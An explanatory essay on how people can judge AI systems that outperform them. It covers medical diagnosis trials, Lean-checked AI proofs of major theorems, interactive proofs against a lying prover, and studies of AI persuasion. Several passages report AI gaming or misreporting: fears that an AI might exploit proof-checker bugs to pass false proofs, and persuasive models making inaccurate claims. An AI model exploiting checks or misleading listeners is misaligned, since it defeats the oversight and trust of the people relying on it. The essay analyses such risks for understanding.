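A hospital might buy the better system and still gain little if its doctors don't recognise good advice. In *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4, which is now long out of date. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* compares the results with those of two randomised studies from 2025. In one, Goh and colleagues asked 92 physicians to decide how to manage patients. In the other, McDuff and colleagues gave 20 internal medicine physicians difficult journal cases, with or without a specially trained Google model. The last column shows how much physicians gained with AI, as a share of the gap between physicians alone and AI alone.

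| Study | Cases | Physicians | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh 2024, diagnosis | 6 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh 2025, management | 5 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff 2025, diagnosis | 302 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

The 2024 result suggests that doctors had much better advice available and mostly failed to use it. However, the scores don't show whether they rejected the advice or never saw it. A physician who asks a chatbot about one symptom may get a worse answer than researchers who give it the whole case. Six cases are also too few to say much about diagnosis in general.

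Physicians appeared to use GPT-4 successfully in the 2025 management trial, but it wasn't much better than they were, so they had only eight points to gain. They may have recognised its good suggestions, or simply copied what it said. Management scores also depend heavily on what the experts who designed the scoring thought a good plan should contain, so a physician or model might have received no credit for a better idea.

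McDuff and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in a list of ten. This made the physicians' task easier, because they could add the AI's suggestions to their own without deciding who was right. They still closed only half the gap with the AI, so they must have left out some correct diagnoses that it would have listed.

The 2026 studies in the same comparison have no group of physicians working with AI, but they show that the systems have pulled further ahead. Brodeur and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 scored 89% on management reasoning tasks and 97% on diagnostic ones. Physicians scored 34% and 74%, much as they had in the two Goh trials. If the tasks are comparable, the possible gain from following good advice on management rose from eight points to 55. Liévin and colleagues found that a Google system's plans for a patient's first visit were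 appropriate 95% of the time, compared with 72% for primary care physicians. In Ferber and colleagues' test on simulated emergency records, AI agents were right in 87.8% of cases and physicians in 78.1%.

Brodeur and colleagues also used 76 real emergency cases. The team graded the diagnoses at three points between a patient's arrival and admission to hospital, according to *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (The Public's Radio). At the first point, o1 named the exact diagnosis or one close to it in 67.1% of cases, against 55.3% for the physicians. The difference is about nine patients, which is encouraging but could be partly luck.

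Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI systems' strong performance has not consistently carried over into clinical practice, and that nearly half of clinical AI studies use simulated scenarios. In most of the studies above, someone had already gathered the patient's information or turned it into a script. In a clinic the doctor usually has to gather it, so the scores for AI alone probably overstate what the systems could do without a doctor.

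### When a human check adds errors

Whether doctors should be able to overrule a system depends on how often each is right when they disagree. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 75 patients out of 100 correctly. Suppose also that, when only one of them is right, the doctor accepts three quarters of the system's correct diagnoses and rejects four fifths of its wrong ones. The table shows how many patients would get the right diagnosis with three systems.

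| Only the doctor is right | Only the system is right | Right if the doctor always defers | Right if the doctor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 18 | 80 | 86 |
| 5 | 20 | 90 | 89 |
| 1 | 24 | 98 | 93 |

The doctor is equally good at telling right advice from wrong in every row. Checking gives six more patients the right diagnosis with the weakest system but about five fewer with the strongest, which makes hardly any mistakes for the doctor to catch and gives a lot of good advice for them to reject. Checking beats deferring only when the mistakes the doctor catches outnumber the correct diagnoses they reject, so a doctor who improved on last year's system may not improve on this year's.

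These figures count every error equally, but some errors do more harm than others. A doctor who rejects two prescriptions slightly better than their own but stops a fatal one has done more good than harm. NOHARM, a benchmark that appears in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, tested 31 language models on 100 real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. In up to 22.2% of cases, a model's recommendations could have caused severe harm. Models that did well on other medical tests were only moderately likely to do well on this one, so a high diagnostic score doesn't justify no longer checking for dangerous advice. However, specialists rated the harm, so the benchmark would also penalise a treatment that they wrongly believed to be dangerous.

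Doctors are most useful as checkers when they have information the system lacks. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1 only text, while a doctor at the bedside can see how ill the patient looks. As long as systems lack such information, they will keep making mistakes that a doctor can catch, even if they reason much better than the doctor. Overruling a system is harder to justify when both have the same information and the doctor just finds its conclusion odd.

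When a doctor and the system disagree about a diagnosis, the doctor can often order a test instead of either side giving way. Few doctors would think of hand sanitiser, but any of them could ask the patient about it and order a blood test once the system had suggested it. Testing lets doctors check a diagnosis they would never have reached themselves, though it leads to some unnecessary tests when the system is wrong. It won't help if the test is too dangerous, or if the patient needs treatment before the result comes back.

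## Mathematics: checking proofs that people did not find

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He had produced it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of computer code long. Reading it at ten seconds a line, for 2,000 hours a year, would take a person about 24 years. But a day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software he had used, announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had full confidence in the proof.

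Doctors testing a diagnostic system have to write an answer key or wait to see what happens to the patients. Mathematicians did not have to do either, because a computer can check a proof written in enough detail, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

### What a proof checker does

A *formal proof* includes every step, even those that proofs written for people leave to the reader, and has been checked exhaustively down to the axioms and the basic rules of logic, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In practice, a computer does the checking. Until recently, writing formal proofs also took a great deal of human labour. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the tightest way to pack spheres, took around 20 years of work. In 2026 AI systems became good enough to write such proofs largely by themselves. Most mathematicians who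 use proof checkers use Lean, together with Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so a = 2m and b = 2n. They must give m + n as the whole number whose double is a + b, and cite the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Lean's checker confirms that the rule exists and gives the claimed result. It doesn't have to find m + n itself, so it can check proofs that it could never have found.

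In Lean, a small program called the kernel has to accept every proof before anyone considers it valid, as Breitner describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026). The AI that wrote the proof can therefore be careless or dishonest without doing any harm, as long as the kernel works.

The simplest way to cheat in Lean would be to assume the conclusion, either by declaring a new axiom or by writing "sorry" where a proof should go. But anyone can have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

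### Checking the Riemann proof

In his announcement, Alpöge said only that he believed he and Claude had found a proof (quoted in Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). He published no conventional paper. Williams says in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the code was probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written.

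Dozens of people compiled it separately and obtained the same exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes. They then ran several checkers on it. nanoda took 28 minutes on a large machine, and con-leche took just over three minutes. Sutherland got no verdict from two older checkers because they didn't support one construction in the proof, but no checker that could process the proof rejected it.

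The volunteers used several checkers because any one might have a bug. Breitner recalls that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people began to worry that an AI might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. He hasn't seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. A false proof would also have had to get past checkers written by different people in different programming languages, so their agreement is much better evidence than agreement between copies of one model.

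All these checkers could share a mistake if Lean's underlying logic were flawed. Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, helped here because each comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is sound. Most of modern mathematics depends on the same assumption. Somebody still has to check those proofs, so some trust is always needed.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped write the proof. This would be worrying if nobody else had checked it. Sutherland also published the files and commands, so anyone whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks.

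### Two theorems that people already believed

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. After a large prize was offered for a proof in 1908, people submitted 621 wrong proofs in the first year, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Andrew Wiles presented his proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles took another year to repair it.

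In September 2026, dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. Mathematicians had accepted the theorem for three decades, so this was mainly a test of whether AI could write a formal proof that large. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's 1995 argument. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had been formalising a more modern proof, congratulated them in Xena's *FLT* (2026).

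Buzzard had also checked the code. His own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 500 gigabytes, as he describes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His check was not fully independent, because he had to borrow the machine from the company under examination. The Riemann proof was better in this respect because many people compiled it.

The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced that its staff and dozens of AI agents had formalised the proof in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the problems they found in the published work were minor, but 34 departures from it were noteworthy. The most serious concerned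 the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found an issue in a published argument for this theorem and used a different argument.

| Theorem | Accepted before the formal proof? | Lines of Lean | Source of the formal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Yes | 13 million | Mathlib |
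| Classification of finite simple groups | Yes | 43.1 million | A library written by AI |
| Riemann hypothesis | No | 17 million | Mathlib |

Mathematicians had been right about the classification but had missed mistakes in the argument for it. The checker assessed the details of this argument more accurately than the experts had. People still have to make the judgement described in the last column of the table.

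### Does the statement say what people meant?

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. In an example from Buzzard's Xena blog, someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This claim is easy to mistake for the theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

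People would discover that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a slip required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, so the claim would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever that sum converges. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. Mathlib's version is that a complex number s has real part ½ whenever zeta is zero at s and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n. The "+ 1" is there because n can be 0. The number 1 is excluded because zeta has no value there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

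A number theorist who knows Lean can compare Mathlib's statement with the textbook version in a few minutes. People wrote it before the proof existed, and Loeffler and Stoll reported on it in July 2025 in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen an easier version. The same project proved a known theorem about prime numbers, which would have been hard if its definitions were badly wrong. After Alpöge released his code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement.

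The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is less certain to be correct. To read it, a person needs around 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them outside Mathlib. These include definitions of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which belong to no regular family, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all of those definitions carefully. He says the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

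This is good evidence that no definition leaves out a real simple group, since the claim that the list is complete would then be false and the proof would fail. But the proof could still succeed if a definition were too broad and let in something extra. Every simple group would still be on the list, but the theorem would be weaker than the one people wanted.

Sometimes the statement that a computer checks isn't the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290 cases that Xena counts, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" might conclude that a computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

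### Questioning a prover that nobody trusts

Lean's kernel has to go through the whole proof, but a judge that can ask questions can sometimes check a claim by reading much less. The computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs* in 1985, and László Babai proposed a similar idea the same year. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power exchanges messages with a prover, which may be far more powerful and may lie. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

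Suppose a judge who can't tell red from green is holding two balls, and someone claims that the balls are different colours. The judge hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls are the same colour, the person can only guess, and has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the judge can be practically certain that the balls differ, even though the judge can't see the difference.

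A hospital could test a program in the same way, by shuffling two scans that look identical to its doctors. If the program always identified which was which, it must be detecting some difference, but the difference could be dust on the scanner rather than cancer.

### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a method in about 1990 that works for very large sums. The small example below uses the function

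g(x, y) = x + 2xy,

with all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The prover claims that the values of g add up to 4 when x and y can each be 0 or 1.

1. The prover sends the expression 4X. This is supposed to be g(X, 0) + g(X, 1), the sum over y with x left open. The verifier substitutes 0 and 1, gets 0 and 4, and sees that they add up to 4.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 3, and puts it into 4X to get 12. The prover now has to show that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) = 12.
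3. The prover sends 3 + 6Y, which is supposed to be g(3, Y). The verifier substitutes 0 and 1, gets 3 and 9, and sees that they add up to 12.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 5, and gets 3 + 30 = 33. It then works out g(3, 5) = 3 + 2 × 3 × 5, which is also 33, and accepts the claim.

If the prover falsely claims that the sum is 10, it can't send 4X, because that would fail the first check. It might send 10X instead, which passes because 0 + 10 = 10. The verifier picks 3 and gets 30, although the true value is 12. The prover must now send another false polynomial, such as 3 + 24Y, which passes because 3 + 27 = 30. The verifier picks 5 and gets 123, which is 22 modulo 101. But g(3, 5) is 33, so the verifier rejects the claim.

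The prover could have escaped detection if the verifier had happened to pick a number where the false expression and the true one agree. The verifier accepts only expressions of the form a + bX, whose graphs are straight lines, and two different lines meet for at most one of the 101 numbers the verifier can pick. The prover has at most one chance in 101 of escaping detection in each of the two rounds, so the probability that a false claim is accepted is at most 2/101, or about 2%. The probability that it is accepted in ten independent runs is less than one in 10¹⁶.

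The verifier must choose its numbers unpredictably. A prover that knew the verifier would choose 3 could send 44 + 23X. At 0 and 1 this gives 44 and 67, which add up to 111, or 10 modulo 101, so it passes the first check. At 3 it gives 113, or 12 modulo 101, which is the true value. The prover could be honest from then on, and the verifier would accept the false total.

The protocol is useful when there are too many values to add directly. If g has 50 variables, there are 2⁵⁰ values to add, about 10¹⁵, but the verifier needs only 50 rounds and one calculation of g. With n variables, a prime modulus p, and no variable raised to a power above d, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most nd/p.

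Many questions that don't look like sums can take this form. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x and "x and y" becomes xy, a logical formula turns into a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up its values over every combination of inputs counts the solutions, as long as the modulus is larger than the highest possible count. A prover can therefore convince a verifier that a huge puzzle has no solution. Presenting a solution is enough to prove that one exists, but nobody knows how to give a short conventional proof for every puzzle that has none.

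### IP = PSPACE

Soon afterwards, Adi Shamir extended the method and proved that the yes-or-no questions that have interactive proofs with an efficient verifier are exactly those that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The first set is called *IP* and the second *PSPACE*. Reasonable here means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

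PSPACE includes the problem of deciding who wins with perfect play in many board games, on boards of any size, provided the rules limit the number of moves. A prover could in principle convince a very weak player that White has a forced win without revealing any of White's moves. Such a proof would be much stronger evidence than a record of won games, which shows only that the person playing White is better than the opponents so far.

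In practice, the prover has to calculate enormous sums, which no machine could do for a game like chess. The theorem shows how much a weak judge can safely accept, but little about what real AI systems can supply. It also shows that a single prover, however intelligent, can't convince an efficient verifier of answers to questions outside PSPACE. A similar theorem covers debate, where two provers contradict each other.

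### Yampolskiy: some explanations are beyond us

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks people won't be able to understand a superintelligence. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he claims that some decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He also claims that no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions.

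In one argument, Yampolskiy considers a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage. An explanation that lists all hundred facts and their weights is useless to a person, but one that gives only the two most important is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. He adds that some descriptions can't be shortened without losing information. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten them all and still tell them apart.

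This shows that a full account of how a system reached an answer may have no short version. But the reason an answer is right can be much shorter than an account of how someone found it. A computer might try dozens of numbers before it factors 8,051, but a person can check the result by multiplying 83 by 97. Yampolskiy himself says that an ideal explanation would be a proof that the decision was correct. The mortgage network is a harder case because there is no proof that an applicant deserves a loan.

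He also suggests that a concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be out of reach, because nobody has ever scored so high. This argument is weak because IQ compares people with each other. On the usual scale, a score of 250 is so far above average that we wouldn't expect anyone in history to have reached it. Like the centiles that GOLEM's builders used, the scale can't measure how difficult an idea is.

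Yampolskiy's argument from automata is better. More powerful machines can recognise languages (sets of strings) that simpler ones can't, and he thinks a superintelligence would compare with us in a similar way. A *finite automaton*, for example, is a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. It can't tell in general whether a string of brackets balances, because it would have to remember how many were open. Suppose it has ten states and is given eleven strings, made up of 0 to 10 opening brackets. At least two of the strings must leave it in the same state. It will then treat those two alike whatever follows, although they need different numbers of closing brackets.

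But these theorems are about machines working alone. A person with a pencil can count far more brackets than they could remember, and a weak verifier can question a prover. Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1992 that even a finite automaton, by questioning a prover, can verify the answer to any problem an ordinary computer can decide in exponential time, provided it can reread the problem and toss coins that the prover doesn't see. The conversation may be extremely long, and the automaton couldn't solve all of these problems without the prover.

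Yampolskiy also warns that an advanced AI could tailor lies to a particular listener. Interactive proofs protect against this where they apply, because no prover, however capable, can raise a false claim's chance of being accepted above a fixed limit. Even a perfect understanding of human psychology would not help the prover, since the verifier only picks random numbers and does arithmetic.

### Deutsch: people can explain anything

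The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He calls people universal explainers, who can come to understand anything that anyone can explain. An ordinary computer can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch argues that if brains are universal in this way too, a superior mind could only be faster or have more memory. People can already increase both with paper and machines.

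Running a program isn't the same as understanding it. With enough patience, a person could carry out by hand every step of the program that found the Riemann proof and still have no idea why the hypothesis is true. Deutsch therefore needs a further claim, that human creativity has no built-in limit. He argues that science has explained much that once seemed beyond us, and that belief in a realm closed to explanation resembles belief in the supernatural. This is a reason for optimism, but past success can't show that there is no limit further on.

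Deutsch's claim also puts no limit on how long understanding can take. He might count Lem's imaginary sentence, which took 135 years to say in a human language, as comprehensible in principle. But someone who has to decide this week whether to follow a system's plan needs an explanation they can understand in that time.

### What interactive proofs settle between them

Interactive proofs show that a weak mind can recognise an answer as right even if it can't work the answer out. This refutes the opposite inference, which readers might draw from Yampolskiy's comparison, but not his claims about comprehension. In the small example, the verifier saw that 33 equals 33 and had good reason to believe the total. It would have had the same reason if the function had been too large to add up directly, but it would have had no idea why the total was what it was. The example doesn't support Deutsch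 either, because the verifier didn't have to explain anything.

Actual proofs are better evidence about comprehension, but so far they are ambiguous. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) describes the proof as almost impossible to read. Alpöge had said that a paper would exceed 250,000 pages, but later admitted he was joking and gave the real figure as about 60,000, most of which he expects to be unnecessary.

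He may well be right, because the first version of an AI proof can be much longer than necessary. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run at Fermat's Last Theorem, in which 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours to write a proof one-seventh as long as the first. A proof may therefore be unreadable only because nobody has tidied it up. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, has a 940-page manuscript with a different approach to the Riemann hypothesis, but he says it is far from ready.

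If mathematicians extract a readable argument from Alpöge's code, that will support Deutsch's view in a case that seemed to count against it. If they fail for ten years, Yampolskiy's view will look more plausible, though Deutsch could reply that they need longer. A success wouldn't refute Yampolskiy either, because he claims only that some decisions are incomprehensible.

### Papers that their authors may not understand

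Theoretical computer scientists already have to decide what to do with results that perhaps nobody involved understands. STOC, a leading conference in the field, changed its rules for 2027 because, its committee explained, AI had made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem, the area, or why anyone studies it. People who write such papers probably couldn't explain their results or answer questions about what to study next.

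The new rules limit each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. The STOC call for papers also requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes that explains the work and what is new about it. All listed authors must be human and take responsibility for the paper. They may use AI but must disclose substantive use.

Despite the limit, STOC's public list shows 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. If the 99 committee members wrote all the reviews themselves, at three per paper, each would have to write about 50. The committee therefore allows reviewers to use AI too, with the authors' consent.

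A video is a sensible but fairly weak test of understanding, because an author can rehearse a script that an AI wrote. It has the same weakness as a verifier whose numbers the prover knows in advance. A live conversation with unexpected questions would be harder to fake, but holding 1,665 of them would take far more of the committee's time.

Understanding a proof is still useful even if a computer can confirm that the theorem is true. STOC exists partly so that researchers can learn about new developments from each other, and mathematicians often value a proof less for its conclusion than for ideas they can use on other problems. Someone who knows only that the Riemann hypothesis is true can use it as a premise, which is already very useful, but has no new method to try on the next problem.

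### Why most questions have no proof checker

A proof checker needs a precise statement, agreed axioms, and a question that those axioms can settle. Few questions outside mathematics meet all three conditions. A computer could check that a treatment plan follows from premises about the patient and the drug, but those premises would still come from examinations and clinical trials. If a premise were false, the plan could seriously harm the patient even though every step of the reasoning was valid.

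Some questions about software come closer to mathematics. Engineers can prove that a program never reads another user's files, if they define "reading" exactly and the hardware works as they assume. Proving that an AI system will treat its users well would first require a precise definition of good treatment. A bad definition would be like the misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, except that experts would have no textbook to check it against.

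Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively. If so, AI may improve fastest on the questions where people least need to trust it, because they can check its answers. A company that asked the same system whether to close a factory would get an answer without a proof, and the system's record in mathematics would help little in deciding whether to follow that advice.

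## People arguing with AI

Someone who argues with an AI about preschool subsidies has to judge its case for themselves, usually within a few minutes, because no proof checker can do it for them. Researchers have now run thousands of such arguments, and most of their studies measure persuasion: the winner is whoever changes more minds. Nobody has verified answers to questions like this one, so the results can't show whether the people who changed their minds were right to do so.

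### Who decides the winner

In February 2019, IBM's Project Debater argued in San Francisco that governments should subsidise preschools. Its opponent was Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world debating championships. About 800 people watched, according to Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave two four-minute speeches and a two-minute summary. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes won.

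Project Debater was a debating system, not a chatbot, and it searched some 400 million newspaper articles for sentences that supported or attacked the motion. It also had a store of general arguments that people had edited, such as the risk that a ban will create a black market. Before its opponent spoke, it listed claims he might make so it could have replies ready.

The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019) reports that support for the subsidies fell from 79% to 62% and opposition rose from 13% to 30%, so Natarajan won. But the starting vote favoured him because, as Slonim and colleagues point out, he could win over 87% of the audience, while the program could win over at most 21%. This imbalance could have produced the result without any difference in skill. If a quarter of the supporters and a quarter of the opponents had switched sides, support would have fallen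 by about 16.5 points, close to the actual fall of 17.

However, more than half of the same audience said that Project Debater had enriched their knowledge of the subject, while only about 20% said so of Natarajan, according to VentureBeat (2019).

A newer system has a much better record, but an AI judged its debates. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, which competes in American policy debate, a school and college format that relies on long quotations from published sources. DeepDebater won 17 of 20 simulated rounds (85%) against cases that people had written, with Google's Gemini reading the transcripts and choosing the winner. With only 20 rounds, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

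Roush and colleagues also tried other AI judges. DeepDebater won 80% of rounds when Claude judged. They report 83% for GPT-4.1, although no whole number of wins in 20 rounds comes to 83%. All three models may favour text written by language models. The evidence from human judges is even more limited. Five experienced debate coaches rated the system's arguments 4.32 out of 5 for quality and human ones 3.65, but they compared only three of each.

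### People against GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people took part in 600 short online debates on American political and social questions, such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each person argued a randomly chosen side against either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and any move towards the opponent's side counted as persuasion.

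When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between people. This means that when GPT-4 and a human debater were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time (odds of 1.81 to 1). Without the information, GPT-4's advantage was small enough to be due to chance. People who received the information were not measurably more persuasive.

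Salvi and colleagues first concluded that the personal information had made GPT-4 more persuasive. In September 2026 they corrected a calculation error (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), *Author Correction*), and the difference between GPT-4 with and without the information is no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07).

In every condition except the one with personalised GPT-4, participants moved on average towards the side the researchers had told them to argue, rather than towards their opponent's. Defending a position seems to have affected them more than hearing it attacked.

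In *Testing the limits of large language models in debating humans*, Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2025) had people and AI agents debate to reach agreement in six-player games. Although some other experiments from this period favoured AI, people in this one found the agents less convincing and less confident than other people.

### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes a model persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults chatted for about nine minutes on average with one of 19 models, which was instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants then rated their agreement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with a control group's.

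Telling the model to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Personal information about the listener added less than half a point to the persuasive effect.

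The researchers also trained a model to predict which reply would change a listener's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about six points to nine, roughly the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version but 12.5 points less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, conversations had about 22 checkable claims, of which six or seven (30%) were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 checkable claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

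The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, and it became no more persuasive. That was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, inaccurate claims added no persuasive effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model that produces claims quickly to persuade people may get more of them wrong, and so mislead people without intending to.

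These effects also occur outside Britain. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an American study in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

### Champion debaters lose

By 2026, AI could beat some of the best debaters in the world. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several leading models with five groups of people. Each persuader chatted in writing with a stranger, who didn't know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. Each stranger rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The table shows how far each group moved the ratings, compared with a chat about a non-political subject.

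| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. None of the 275 people in the four groups other than the canvassers was more persuasive than the AI once the researchers allowed for chance.

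Some of the debaters then had two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the listener's view, and find out what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but they didn't become significantly more persuasive. The table's last row comes from a separate analysis, in which the AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points.

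When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Normally it wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the restriction, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The AI probably won before because it could say more in the time, but the restriction changed both length and speed, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

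Slonim and colleagues had thought it implausible that a debater could win with a strategy that people couldn't follow. In these conversations, people could presumably follow each claim, but they had no time to check it, because the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, or about 23 seconds per claim. Listeners were only slightly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false (correlation 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

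The effects were large at first but mostly wore off. About five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to Claude gave on average 21 pence more than the control group, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. Neither effect was detectable when the researchers repeated the offer about four and a half months later.

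All these conversations took place in writing, between strangers, and the listeners were paid volunteers. A friend, or a politician speaking in person, might do better against AI than the debaters did.

### What losing an argument proves

Suppose you are 70% sure that you are right about something, and then you lose an argument about it. How far your confidence should fall depends on how often this opponent would beat you if you were right, and how often if you were wrong:

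odds that you are right after losing = odds before × P(lose | right) ÷ P(lose | wrong).

Suppose you are right in 70 out of 100 arguments with an opponent who beats you 60% of the time when you are right and 90% of the time when you are wrong. You would lose 42 of the arguments in which you were right and 27 of the other 30. You would have been right in 42 of your 69 losses, so after losing an argument you should be 61% sure you were right.

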